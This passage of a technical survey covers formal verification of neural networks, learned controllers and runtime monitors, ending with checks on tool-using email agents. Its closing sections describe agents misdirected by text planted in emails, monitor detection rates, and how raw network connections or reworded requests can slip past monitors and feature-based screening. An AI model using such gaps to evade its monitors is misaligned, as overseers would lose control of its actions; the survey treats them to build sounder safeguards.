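| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

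VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, which are image classifiers with the same basic design as language models. Yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance and only 62% of the transformer instances. Vibecheck solved 16 of the 18 VGG-16 instances and 56% of the transformer instances.

Size can be a misleading guide to how hard a network is to verify, partly because the number of inputs also matters. The lattice networks in the table have only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the square of possible inputs into a million small squares and bound the output on each. With 3,072 inputs, cutting every range in half would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, so the verifier usually has to split on neurons instead.

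Difficulty also depends on the property being verified. In the VGG-16 instances, the verifier checks whether small changes to a photograph can change the network's answer, and some instances allow changes to only one pixel. When an image barely changes, most neurons probably stay on or stay off. Those neurons behave linearly, so the verifier never needs to split them. The number of neurons that can switch within the permitted region is therefore a better guide to difficulty than the total number. ReluSplitter, a program used to create another of the benchmarks, makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more neurons can switch, without changing the function it computes.

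Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this sometimes makes it much less accurate. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained image classifiers and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per classifier, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier, trained to resist small changes to its images, labeled 85% of ordinary images correctly, but verification ran out of time on 14% of the test images. A second, with the same architecture but trained to resist changes four times as large, labeled only 58% of ordinary images correctly, but verification ran out of time on only 1% of the test images, even though its proofs had to cover the larger changes.

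The vision transformers are hard to verify mainly because they use attention, a step that computes how much each part of the input should influence each other part. Attention multiplies changing quantities, raises numbers to powers and divides. Splitting the range of a product only reduces the error, whereas splitting a ReLU neuron at zero makes its formula exact. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the transformers, which have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly. They also removed images that simple bounds could handle, so the 62% is a share of the harder cases.

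Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This would be a large advance if the proofs are correct, but the benchmark is poorly suited to exposing false proofs because its designers had also removed images with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its result needs a separate check before anyone relies on it.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

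Most of these proofs treat a network's weights and sums as exact real numbers, so a property they prove may fail in the program that runs the network. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round after each step. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

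Rounding also caused problems for the competition's organisers. They used to accept counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by a tiny amount, so one tool's proof of a property and another tool's "counterexample" to it could both count as correct. In 2026 they required each counterexample's input to meet the conditions exactly, and ran the network on it with one fixed version of the software. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because a case very close to the boundary could still give a different result on other software.

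A verifier can protect its own calculations from rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT, which came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers. Engineers still have to allow for rounding on the machine that will run the network. This is easier when the proven bound is well within the limit. The proof that y is at most 1, when the limit is 1.5, leaves a margin of 0.5, which is far larger than any rounding error in a network with two neurons. Large language models perform vastly more additions, often with fewer digits, so their rounding errors have more chances to build up.

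### Attempts on language models

One of the competition's benchmarks involves text. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters sorts these lists into two classes, for example by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. The benchmark's designers reworded each sentence in several ways, represented each version as a point with 30 coordinates, and drew the smallest box around those points. The verifier had to prove that the small network assigns every point in the box to the correct class.

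α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 instances, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a point in the box need not match any real sentence. The proofs cover the small network but not the language model in front of it, which could place a new rewording outside the box. Developers could use such a classifier to screen the email agent's messages, but they would have proved nothing about the agent's own network.

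Researchers who work on language models often use GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its smallest version has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16, but it is a transformer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on the attention step in the first two of GPT-2's 12 layers, for small changes to five sample inputs. The bounds apply to intermediate values rather than to the text the model writes.

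Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that standard programs for bound propagation must fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single GPU. They spread this data over several GPUs, using techniques first developed for training large models. This lets a verifier handle a larger network, but it does not make the bounds tighter.

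#### Proofs that use a model's internal structure

The braking proof was short because engineers understood why the robot was safe. Some researchers hope that understanding how a language model works internally could shorten proofs about it in the same way. They often train a simpler network to imitate one part of the model. The simpler network's neurons, called features, tend to respond to recognisable topics, so people can label them.

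*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how fragile the resulting explanations can be. In one example, the most active features for a request concern growing a pathogen. After a small change of wording, they concern workplace culture, so someone screening requests by their features would let the reworded one through.

Ladner and Althoff then used a verifier to bound how far the simpler network can differ from the part of GPT-2 it imitates, across a region around each sentence that represents rewordings. For one such network at layer 1, the difference was typically less than 1 in every coordinate, which is about as much as rewordings changed GPT-2's own values. The differences were larger at later layers. Training the simpler network with verification in mind reduced the proved bound at layer 6 by about 90%. But the proof that a feature would stay among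 the 20 most active after rewording succeeded for only two or three of the 20. This is partly because minor rewordings change GPT-2 itself, altering its prediction of the next word 21% of the time.

Each of these proofs covers one layer. To join them into a proof about all of GPT-2, researchers would have to show that every possible output of one block lies inside the input region that the next proof assumes. The regions are not yet large enough. At layer 6, for example, Ladner and Althoff found theirs about five times too small.

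*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) studies a circuit, which is a part of a network that produces a particular behaviour. This GPT-2-scale circuit uses simplified components that are easier to check. The verifier checks it separately on each prompt in a fixed list, using exact fractions instead of rounded numbers.

For each prompt, the verifier can also calculate how much the circuit's internal numbers can change without changing its answer. Before it chooses a word, the circuit produces a list of numbers r. The score of word t is u_t · r + b_t, where u_t is a list of weights and b_t is a constant. If no number in r changes by more than ε, the lead of the winning word y over a rival t shrinks by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the entries of u_y and u_t. With a lead of 3 and a sum of 60, the winner stays ahead of that rival as long as ε is below 0.05. The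 calculation is exact and needs no splitting. But ε measures a change in r, and the formula does not show which changes to the prompt would cause it. The proof also does not cover prompts not on the list.

#### Translation into weighted automata

Another approach is to replace the transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time and multiplies numbers attached to its transitions. Verifiers already handle these machines well, and algorithms for comparing and checking them have long existed. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to translate a single-layer transformer into a weighted automaton.

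Attention computes a weighted average, so a machine can calculate it by keeping running totals as it reads. Agarwal and colleagues use this to rewrite the attention layer as a recurrent network, which processes text one symbol at a time. But the weights depend on the last symbol, so a machine that reads from left to right would need separate totals for each possible last symbol.

The next step is to build a table of the recurrent network's outputs, with a row for every string up to a chosen length, and derive an approximate automaton from the table. GPT-2's vocabulary contains about 50,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so strings of up to three tokens would need more than 10¹⁴ rows. The translation is therefore a mathematical construction for very small models and not yet a practical tool for language models.

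Agarwal and colleagues also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs have nearly the same probabilities as those of some automaton. The test needs only samples of the outputs, so it could apply to a model whose weights are secret. But small differences in probability still allow rare failures. If the differences add up to 0.01, for example, the automaton might never print a certain password while the model prints it in one reply out of 200. A proof that the automaton never prints the password would then not hold for the model.

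The paper also explains why a verifier has to look inside a model or restrict its inputs. If the verifier can only submit prompts and read the answers, in the worst case it must try nearly every prompt, because any prompt it skips could violate the property. GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

#### Statistical guarantees

Some tools give a probability when they cannot find a proof. NNV and its successor n2v, both from Vanderbilt University, include a method called conformal prediction. If someone runs a network on 999 random inputs and records the largest error, the chance that one more random input produces a larger error is at most 1 in 1,000. This bound holds for a network of any size because the method needs only the network's outputs.

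The guarantee requires the new input to come from the same source as the others. That assumption may be reasonable for a sensor on an aircraft engine running under steady conditions, but it isn't for the email agent, because attackers choose what they send it.

Failing to find a violation does not prove that there is none, as SobolBox's results in the competition show. The tool samples a network's inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs, and can report that a property holds without proving it. Its developer describes these verdicts as unsound. On a benchmark of 21 instances about image-generating networks, SobolBox answered 19 correctly and two incorrectly.

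### Does undecidability rule out verified general AI?

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) gives a precise form of the concern that Turing's halting theorem makes such verification pointless for general AI. The paper defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer; as trusted if people assume it is safe; and as an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve. It proves that no system can be all three.

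Suppose a system A judges whether programs always halt, and a program G runs A on G itself. G runs forever if A outputs that G always halts, and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it can never output that G halts, because that would make the output false. G therefore stops, and anyone who accepts that A is safe has proved that G halts. The simplest version of the argument assumes that A always finishes and never answers at random, but the full proof does not need these assumptions.

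The theorem is correct under these definitions, but it does not show that a powerful AI must be dangerous or that engineers cannot verify one. System A fails to count as an AGI only because it never gives the right answer about a program that somebody designed to defeat it. Every sound verifier leaves some questions about programs unanswered, but engineers still find such verifiers useful. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions might allow a system to have all three properties.

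The halting theorem also does not apply to a single pass through a fixed network, which always ends after a limited number of steps. GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens, so it has about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible inputs of full length. A computer with enough time could answer any yes-or-no question about the output of one pass by running the network on every possible input. Such questions are therefore decidable, although no computer will ever have enough time to check every input.

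No verifier can always predict what an agent will do if the agent can write and run programs with no limit on its memory. Suppose a user tells the email agent to run a program and to send the payroll file when the program finishes. To predict whether the agent will ever send the file, a verifier must determine whether the program halts, which no verifier can do for every program. A hand-written agent with access to a command line would pose the same problem.

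However, the theorem is about methods that must work on every possible program, and the question may be simple for a particular one. A programmer can easily prove that a loop counting down from ten will stop. Engineers can also design an agent to make the important questions easy to answer. If all outgoing mail has to pass through a short program that rejects payroll attachments, a verifier can prove that the agent never sends one, whether or not the agent's other programs ever halt.

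## Proving a learned controller safe together with the machine it drives

The network proofs described so far cover a single pass from input to output. A network that steers a machine runs repeatedly, and each output changes its next input. Tran, Xiang and Johnson (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, point out that the property to be proved also changes, from one that usually concerns the network's outputs to one that concerns the machine's state, such as its position and speed. The verifier therefore has to analyse the controller and the physical process together over time, as a closed loop. Engineers can also automate most of the tasks below with hand-written rules, so these tasks give an idea of how much difficulty learning alone adds to verification.

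### Following the set of possible states

Suppose engineers replace the warehouse robot's steering rules with a small neural network that keeps the robot in the middle of an aisle, with racks 1 metre away on either side. Let x be the robot's distance to the right of the centre line, in metres. At each step the network reads x and outputs a sideways correction u, and the robot moves to x + u. Assume the network has learned u = −0.5x, which halves the distance at each step.

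Closed-loop reachability starts from a set of possible robot states, such as all positions between −0.2 and 0.2. The verifier bounds the network's outputs over this set, applies the equations of motion to get the next set, and repeats. If no set contains an unsafe state, the robot is safe for the number of steps computed.

A verifier that tracks only ranges calculates that u is between −0.1 and 0.1, so x + u is between −0.3 and 0.3. The range has grown, although the robot moves closer to the centre from any starting position. Each further step multiplies the range by 1.5. After four steps it is about ±1.01 metres and the verifier reports a possible collision with the racks, although the real robot is within 1.25 centimetres of the centre line. This error arises because the ranges include cases where the robot is on the right and the network steers it further right, which never happens.

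The remedy is to keep track of how u depends on x. Suppose the verifier proves that u is always within 0.01 of −0.5x. The range of x then shrinks from ±0.2 to ±0.11, then to ±0.065, and eventually approaches ±0.02. Because ±0.11 lies inside ±0.2, this also proves that a robot that starts within 20 centimetres of the centre line will never get further away than that.

Enclosing sets of states in upright boxes also causes errors. A square that turns by 45 degrees needs an upright box 1.41 times as wide to contain it. After eight such turns, the square is back where it began, but a verifier that draws a new box around the turned previous one at every step ends with a box 16 times as wide. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, think this is probably why their box-based verifier was less precise than a rival on vehicles that turn. A verifier can avoid redrawing the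 box at every step by treating several steps as one network, but the larger network is harder to analyse.

### Certificates that a network learns

The alternative is to find a function of the state that proves the property without following the machine step by step. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes three kinds of such functions.

A Lyapunov function is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls as the machine moves. It proves that the machine settles at the target from anywhere in a certain region. A barrier function is low where the machine may start and high in every unsafe state, and it never rises past a threshold between the two as the machine moves. It proves that the machine never becomes unsafe, but not that it reaches the target. The braking invariant for hand-written controllers has this form, with v²/(2b) − d as the function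 and zero as the threshold. A contraction metric measures the distance between neighbouring paths and proves that this distance shrinks, so the machine can follow a moving target.

In the aisle, x² can serve as a Lyapunov function. The new distance from the centre line is at most 0.5|x| + 0.01, which is smaller than |x| whenever the robot is more than 2 centimetres away. So x² falls until the robot is within 2 centimetres of the centre line, but this does not prove that the robot gets any closer.

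For most machines, nobody can guess such a function, so researchers train a second network to be one. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train the controller and a Lyapunov function together. They first train on states both inside and outside the region from which the machine currently seems to recover. For a pole balanced on a cart, this region was less than 1% of the training area, so almost every random sample would have missed it. They then search for states where the function does not decrease, and train on those until the search finds none.

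A search can miss a bad state, so the proof comes from the verifier α,β-CROWN, which checks the finished function over the whole region except a small area around the target. The proof does not depend on how training found the function. Li and colleagues obtained regions with 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods, and where verification succeeded, it ran 40 to 10,000 times faster than an older general-purpose solver.

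Large systems and networks are still a problem. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) notes that exact checks of learned certificates can be difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work.

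Some systems avoid this limit because of their structure. Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables and a traffic network with 1,000. They needed only a simulator they could query, not the equations of motion. Their method requires the system to be monotone, which for traffic means that adding cars now never leads to fewer cars later. If the danger is overcrowding, the fullest case is then the worst, and checking it covers all the emptier ones. But someone has to know in advance that the system is monotone, usually from its physics.

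### The ARCH competition

The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems holds an annual friendly competition to test the progress of reachability tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, on 12 benchmarks. Each benchmark combines a neural controller with a mathematical model of a machine.

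| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind a braking car | 6 | 5 s | Proved by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three controllers | 4 | 5 or 20 s | All proved |
| Simple car driving to a target | 4 | 10 s | Proved |
| Neural version of ACAS X | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | Proved for slower descents, violated for faster ones |
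| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | Proved by three tools |
| Double pendulum, two controllers | 4 | 0.4 or 1 s | One proved, one violated |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 3 s | Proved by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved by two tools |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, two controllers | 4 | 6 s | Both proved |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | 10 s | Proved only for a smaller set of starting states |
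| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Proved only for a smaller set of starting states |

The number of variables does not explain which benchmarks were hard. CORA verified the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes after dividing the starting states into 1,024 pieces. No tool verified the docking spacecraft, which has only four variables. Simulated dockings looked stable, but the set of possible states that CORA computed grew out of control. Sasaki and colleagues blame the safety rule, which limits the spacecraft's speed by a nonlinear formula that depends on its distance from the other craft. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof over 10 seconds must cover 500 steps. CORA completed that proof only after the range of each of the four starting values was cut to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

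The training method greatly affected verification time. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the obstacle-course controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and 2.3 seconds to verify the one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

Results can also depend on small modelling choices. The single pendulum's controller meets its requirement if it updates every 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies. The same controller fails if it is assumed to respond continuously, as it was in the immrax analysis. The tools analysed the neural version of ACAS X under one fixed rule for how the pilot accelerates, so their results do not cover every response that the benchmark allows.

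*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) lists a fifth tool, NNV, among that year's participants. The benchmarks and hardware were the same in both years, and the four returning tools proved, refuted and left open essentially the same cases. The main change was speed; JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on one double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Akinwande and colleagues tested the new verifier in *Closing the Loop* on discrete-time versions of the 2025 benchmarks. It too failed on the docking spacecraft, and it also failed on the quadrotor.

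All the controllers in the competition have fewer than 1,000 neurons. Verifiers can prove some properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters in isolation, but they can handle only much smaller networks when the proof must also cover the machine being controlled. For small controllers like these, using a learned controller adds some computing time and leaves a few cases unsolved. Verification becomes much harder when the controller relies on visual input.

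### A generator in place of the camera

The competition's controllers receive the machine's state as a short list of numbers. A controller with a camera receives an image, and nobody has an equation that gives every image a camera might record from a given position.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem for a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. From an 8-by-16-pixel image from a camera on the wing, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, and the angle between its heading and the runway, θ. A rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The equations of motion are short, but the network has 128 inputs, and almost every combination of pixel values looks nothing like a runway.

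The researchers trained a second network, a generator, to draw the runway. Its inputs are p, θ and two numbers that represent everything else that changes the picture, such as how much of a painted dash is in view. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and a verifier can treat it like a controller that reads the state directly.

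They divided the possible values of p and θ into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. From any start within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of straight ahead, the aircraft gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. For some starts near the edge and pointing outwards, the verifier could not rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway, and the aircraft probably does.

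This proof assumes that the generator can produce every image the camera records. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, and left other weather and times of day to future work. They also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers, because the generator produced flawed images near the ends of the range. To test the assumption, they calculated how far each training image was from the nearest image the generator could produce. The worst mismatch was a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This result is reassuring for the training images, but the test did not cover conditions absent from the data, such as puddles or snow.

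#### Better proofs about the generator

Later work has mostly made the calculation more precise. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) repeated the taxiing study but preserved the link between position and steering, and analysed two steps at a time. This shrank the calculated region where the aircraft could end up from 661 cells to 240.

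They also studied a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle, dividing the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. When they analysed one step at a time, they could not prove any cell safe, even for a car 60 metres away that was barely moving. Each cell covers 60 centimetres of distance. A car in the slowest row of cells moves at most 1.5 centimetres per step, but the verifier rounds this up to a whole cell, so in the analysis the car keeps moving forward until it hits the obstacle. When they analysed three steps at a time, they proved 2,669 cells safe and left 3,868 undecided.

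Running the controller half as often reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 7.4%, because there were fewer rounding steps. This made the design easier to verify but a little less safe. The car braked slightly worse, and the number of cells with a simulated crash rose by 1.7%.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, have since decided every cell of the greyscale version, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failing run in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 GPU-hours, or about six weeks on one GPU. For a colour version, they trained a new generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as the lighting, so that the proof covers a stated range of conditions. They decided 82% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours, and nearly all the undecided cells were ones they had not yet analysed. The images are only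 32 by 32 pixels.

The more accurate network again made safety harder to prove. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, the researchers proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network processing the images, but only 10 with a large network that uses attention. The large network's distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

Akinwande and colleagues trained their generator on simulated images and state that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. More computing power would let a verifier decide more cells, but it would not provide that guarantee.

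### Perception contracts and error rates

Another approach leaves the images out of the proof. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes perception contracts, which specify how the network's estimate must relate to the true state. Engineers prove that the machine is safe whenever the contract holds, and use labelled data to judge whether the network satisfies it.

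Suppose the warehouse robot now uses a camera to estimate its distance from the centre line, with an error of e metres, and corrects by half of its estimate. From position x, it moves to x − 0.5(x + e), or 0.5x − 0.5e. If both x and e are between −0.2 and 0.2, the new position is too. So a robot that starts within 20 centimetres of the centre line stays within 20 centimetres of it, as long as the camera meets the contract "the error never exceeds 20 centimetres".

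A contract can also allow different errors in different places. When the robot is 20 centimetres right of centre, an estimate that is 60 centimetres too far right only makes it steer harder to the left, and it ends up 20 centimetres left of centre. An estimate more than 20 centimetres too far left would take it out of bounds. A network can satisfy such a contract more easily than one that sets the same limit everywhere.

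A network verifier cannot check the contract, because the contract depends on the robot's true position, which is not among the network's inputs. Engineers have to compare the network's estimates with measured positions, in a simulator or on an instrumented vehicle. In work on automated landing that Mitra and colleagues survey, researchers used such comparisons to find ranges of lighting and sun angle in which the contract held and the landing was provably safe. The proof about the machine is rigorous, but its main assumption is the contract, which has been checked only on samples.

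If occasional large errors are unavoidable, engineers can use error rates instead. For each true state, they count how often the network gives each possible estimate. Suppose that, in 1,000 test images taken from the left of the centre line, the network outputs "left" 950 times, "centre" 45 times and "right" 5 times. Engineers then use these frequencies as probabilities in a model of the whole system, and a model checker computes the chance that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway. Some researchers add confidence intervals to allow for the limited number of images.

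The result depends on whether the test images resemble those in operation, and it can also depend on how errors cluster. If errors in successive images are independent, the chance that the network outputs "right" twice in a row is 1 in 40,000. But a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause one in the next, so the real chance could be closer to 1 in 200.

### What would replace the equations of motion for the email agent

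A closed-loop proof needs a state, a rule for how the state changes, a description of what the controller observes, and a set of unsafe states. The email agent's state includes files, messages and account balances, and each tool changes them by an exact rule. A payment of 50 pounds, for example, reduces the balance by 50 pounds.

Reachability analysis works on such rules and can find failures that a check of single actions would miss. Suppose the mail program refuses to attach the payroll file. A verifier that looks two steps ahead finds that the agent can copy the file under another name and attach the copy. If the copy command also copies the file's "confidential" label, and the mail program refuses every labelled file, the verifier can prove that the agent cannot attach the file this way. It does not have to analyse the language model, because it can assume the model may choose any command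 at any time. The steering proof could not make the same assumption about the controller, because a robot that may steer in any direction can hit the racks.

The proof applies only to what the tools' rules cover. If the agent types the salaries into a message, the information passes through the language model, where the labels don't track it. To prevent this without analysing the model, developers would need a rule that blocks all outgoing mail once the agent has read the file.

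People's replies are harder still, because they have no transition rule and could be any text. After each reply, what the verifier established about the model's earlier inputs is of little use. In the aisle example, a careless calculation no longer gave a useful estimate of the robot's position after four steps. A better calculation fixed the problem because the steering pulls the robot back to the centre, but no known law pulls a conversation back in a similar way.

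Developers could adapt the method of the taxiing studies by using a second language model to simulate the people who write to the agent. The proof would then cover only the replies that this model can produce. Replies are harder to model than runway images. An image depends mostly on two numbers and a few conditions such as the light, whereas a reply depends on what its writer knows and wants, which nobody has reduced to a short list of variables. Unlike runway images, replies may also come from an attacker, who would look for exactly the messages that the second model never writes.

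Perception contracts carry over where somebody can establish the truth. "The agent never treats an outside address as a colleague's" is a usable contract because ordinary software could check each address against the company's directory, without relying on the model's estimate. "The agent never misjudges what the sender intends" has the same form, but developers could label only those past messages whose intention later became clear, and those labels would not cover a new kind of fraud.

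## Checking actions while the system runs

Closed-loop proofs work only for networks far smaller than a language model. Runtime assurance avoids this limit by leaving the network unverified. Ordinary software checks each action before it takes effect and blocks or replaces any action that would break the specification. Engineers then need to verify only that software and whatever takes over from the network.

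### The Simplex architecture

A Simplex system has three parts. An advanced controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A simple controller, which engineers have verified, can keep the machine safe if it takes over while the machine is in a known set of states. A decision module watches the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves that set. The simple controller does not have to perform the machine's usual task well. Zheng and colleagues give emergency braking, hovering and driving at restricted speed as examples of what it might do.

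Suppose a large neural network now drives the warehouse robot, and the simple controller only brakes, at 2 m/s². The network proposes an acceleration ten times a second. The decision module calculates where the robot would be after one more cycle at that acceleration. If the robot could still stop before a worker walking at up to 1.5 m/s reached it, the module accepts the proposal. Otherwise, the simple controller brakes.

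Suppose the robot is moving at 1.9 m/s, the nearest worker is 3 metres away, and the network proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². In a tenth of a second the robot would travel 0.195 metres and reach 2 m/s. It would then need one second and one metre to stop. A worker could walk 1.65 metres in those 1.1 seconds. The total is 2.845 metres, which is less than the 3 metres between them, so the module accepts the proposal.

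The worker does walk towards the robot, and a tenth of a second later the gap is 2.655 metres. The network now proposes to hold the speed at 2 m/s. That would require a gap of 2.85 metres, made up of 0.2 metres for the robot's movement in the next cycle, 1 metre for its braking and 1.65 metres for the distance the worker could walk. The gap is too small, so the module switches to the simple controller. The robot stops after 1 metre and the worker covers at most 1.5 metres while it brakes, which leaves at least 15 centimetres between them.

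Engineers can prove that this robot is never moving when it touches a person, whatever the network proposes. The invariant is that the robot can still stop in time. The decision module checks that a proposal preserves this invariant before accepting it, and braking preserves it for the same reason as in the earlier braking proof. The theorem assumes that the robot starts in a safe state, that the brakes and the decision module work as modelled, that the scanner measures distances correctly, and that nobody moves faster than 1.5 m/s.

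The theorem would still hold if a random-number generator replaced the network, so it establishes nothing about the network, which might steer the robot in circles or toward people so often that it keeps having to brake. Simplex removes most of the difficulty that learning causes, as long as the decision module does not depend on a learned component. If a neural network estimates the distance to the worker from camera images, the proof again needs an assumption about that network's errors.

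### Shields and control barrier functions

A shield lets the learned controller choose any action except the unsafe ones. Designers can work out which actions are unsafe by treating the machine and its surroundings as opponents in a game with a finite number of positions. An action is unsafe if the surroundings could respond in a way that makes a violation of the safety rule unavoidable. Suppose the warehouse robot must never share aisle 4 with a forklift, and a forklift is waiting at the far end. Entering the aisle doesn't itself break the rule, but the forklift could drive in before the robot gets out, so the shield forbids entry.

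Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous quantities such as speed. Engineers check the barrier certificates from the previous section before a machine goes into use, while a control barrier function also works during operation, as a filter that replaces a dangerous command with the closest safe one.

For a robot that drives straight at a wall, let h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking rate. This is the room that would be left after full braking, so the robot is safe while h is at least zero. The filter limits how fast h may fall by requiring dh/dt ≥ −αh, where α is a constant that the engineers choose. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so it never becomes negative. If the robot accelerates at a, then dh/dt = −v(1 + a/b), and the requirement becomes

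a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

With a maximum braking rate of 2 m/s² and an α of 1 per second, a robot moving at 2 m/s may hold its speed 3 metres from the wall but not accelerate. At the same speed, it would have to brake at 1 m/s² or harder at 2 metres, and fully at 1 metre. The filter slows the robot gradually, whereas the Simplex module does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes hard. The formula assumes continuous control, so a robot that makes ten decisions a second needs an extra margin for the delay between them.

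### Four conditions, and whether an email agent meets them

These methods need a state that software can observe, a specification written in terms of that state, a safe fallback, and enough time to switch to it. They don't depend on physical parts such as wheels or brakes.

| Condition | Warehouse robot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observable state | Speed, and distance to the nearest person | Commands, addresses, files read and approvals, but not intentions |
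| Specification over that state | Never touch a person while moving | Never pay a new payee without approval |
| Safe fallback | Brake and stay stopped | Refuse, pause or ask the user |
| Time to switch | A decision every 0.1 seconds, with room to brake | Each action can wait for a check, but earlier steps may be irreversible |

The agent's state is in some ways easier to observe than the robot's. The robot's scanner measures distance with some error, while the software that sends an email has the exact address. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) state in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* that a monitor can give a guarantee only if it intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts. Their monitor covers an agent's tools and common web libraries, but not a program that opens a raw network connection. An email agent that can write and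 run programs could write such a program, so its developers would also have to restrict what its programs can do.

A monitor also needs a record of the facts that its rules mention. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, checked temporal-logic rules against recorded runs from AgentDojo, a test in which text is planted in emails and documents to misdirect an agent. They wanted to require approval before risky actions such as deletions and payments. None of the 6,899 runs contained an approval, because the test gives the user no chance to approve anything, so a rule forbidding payment without approval forbade every payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs.

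This problem seems fixable. In τ-bench, a customer-service test with a simulated customer, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before a change to the company's data in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. Rules that use more of the history also raise fewer false alarms. One such rule is

□(pay(p) → ◆known(p)),

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". It allows a payment to p only if p has already appeared as a payee or sender in the account data. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule against every payment fired in 44% of the harmless runs, and this one in 24%. Detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. Since outsiders can write some of the text that an agent reads, Kekatos and colleagues recommend trusting a payee only if the name came back from a lookup that the agent itself made.

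The agent's fallback, refusing to act, is weaker than the robot's. Refusing to send a message is usually safe, but refusing to pay a bill on its due date may not be. Refusal is also no help if the monitor detects the harm only after the agent has sent the message.

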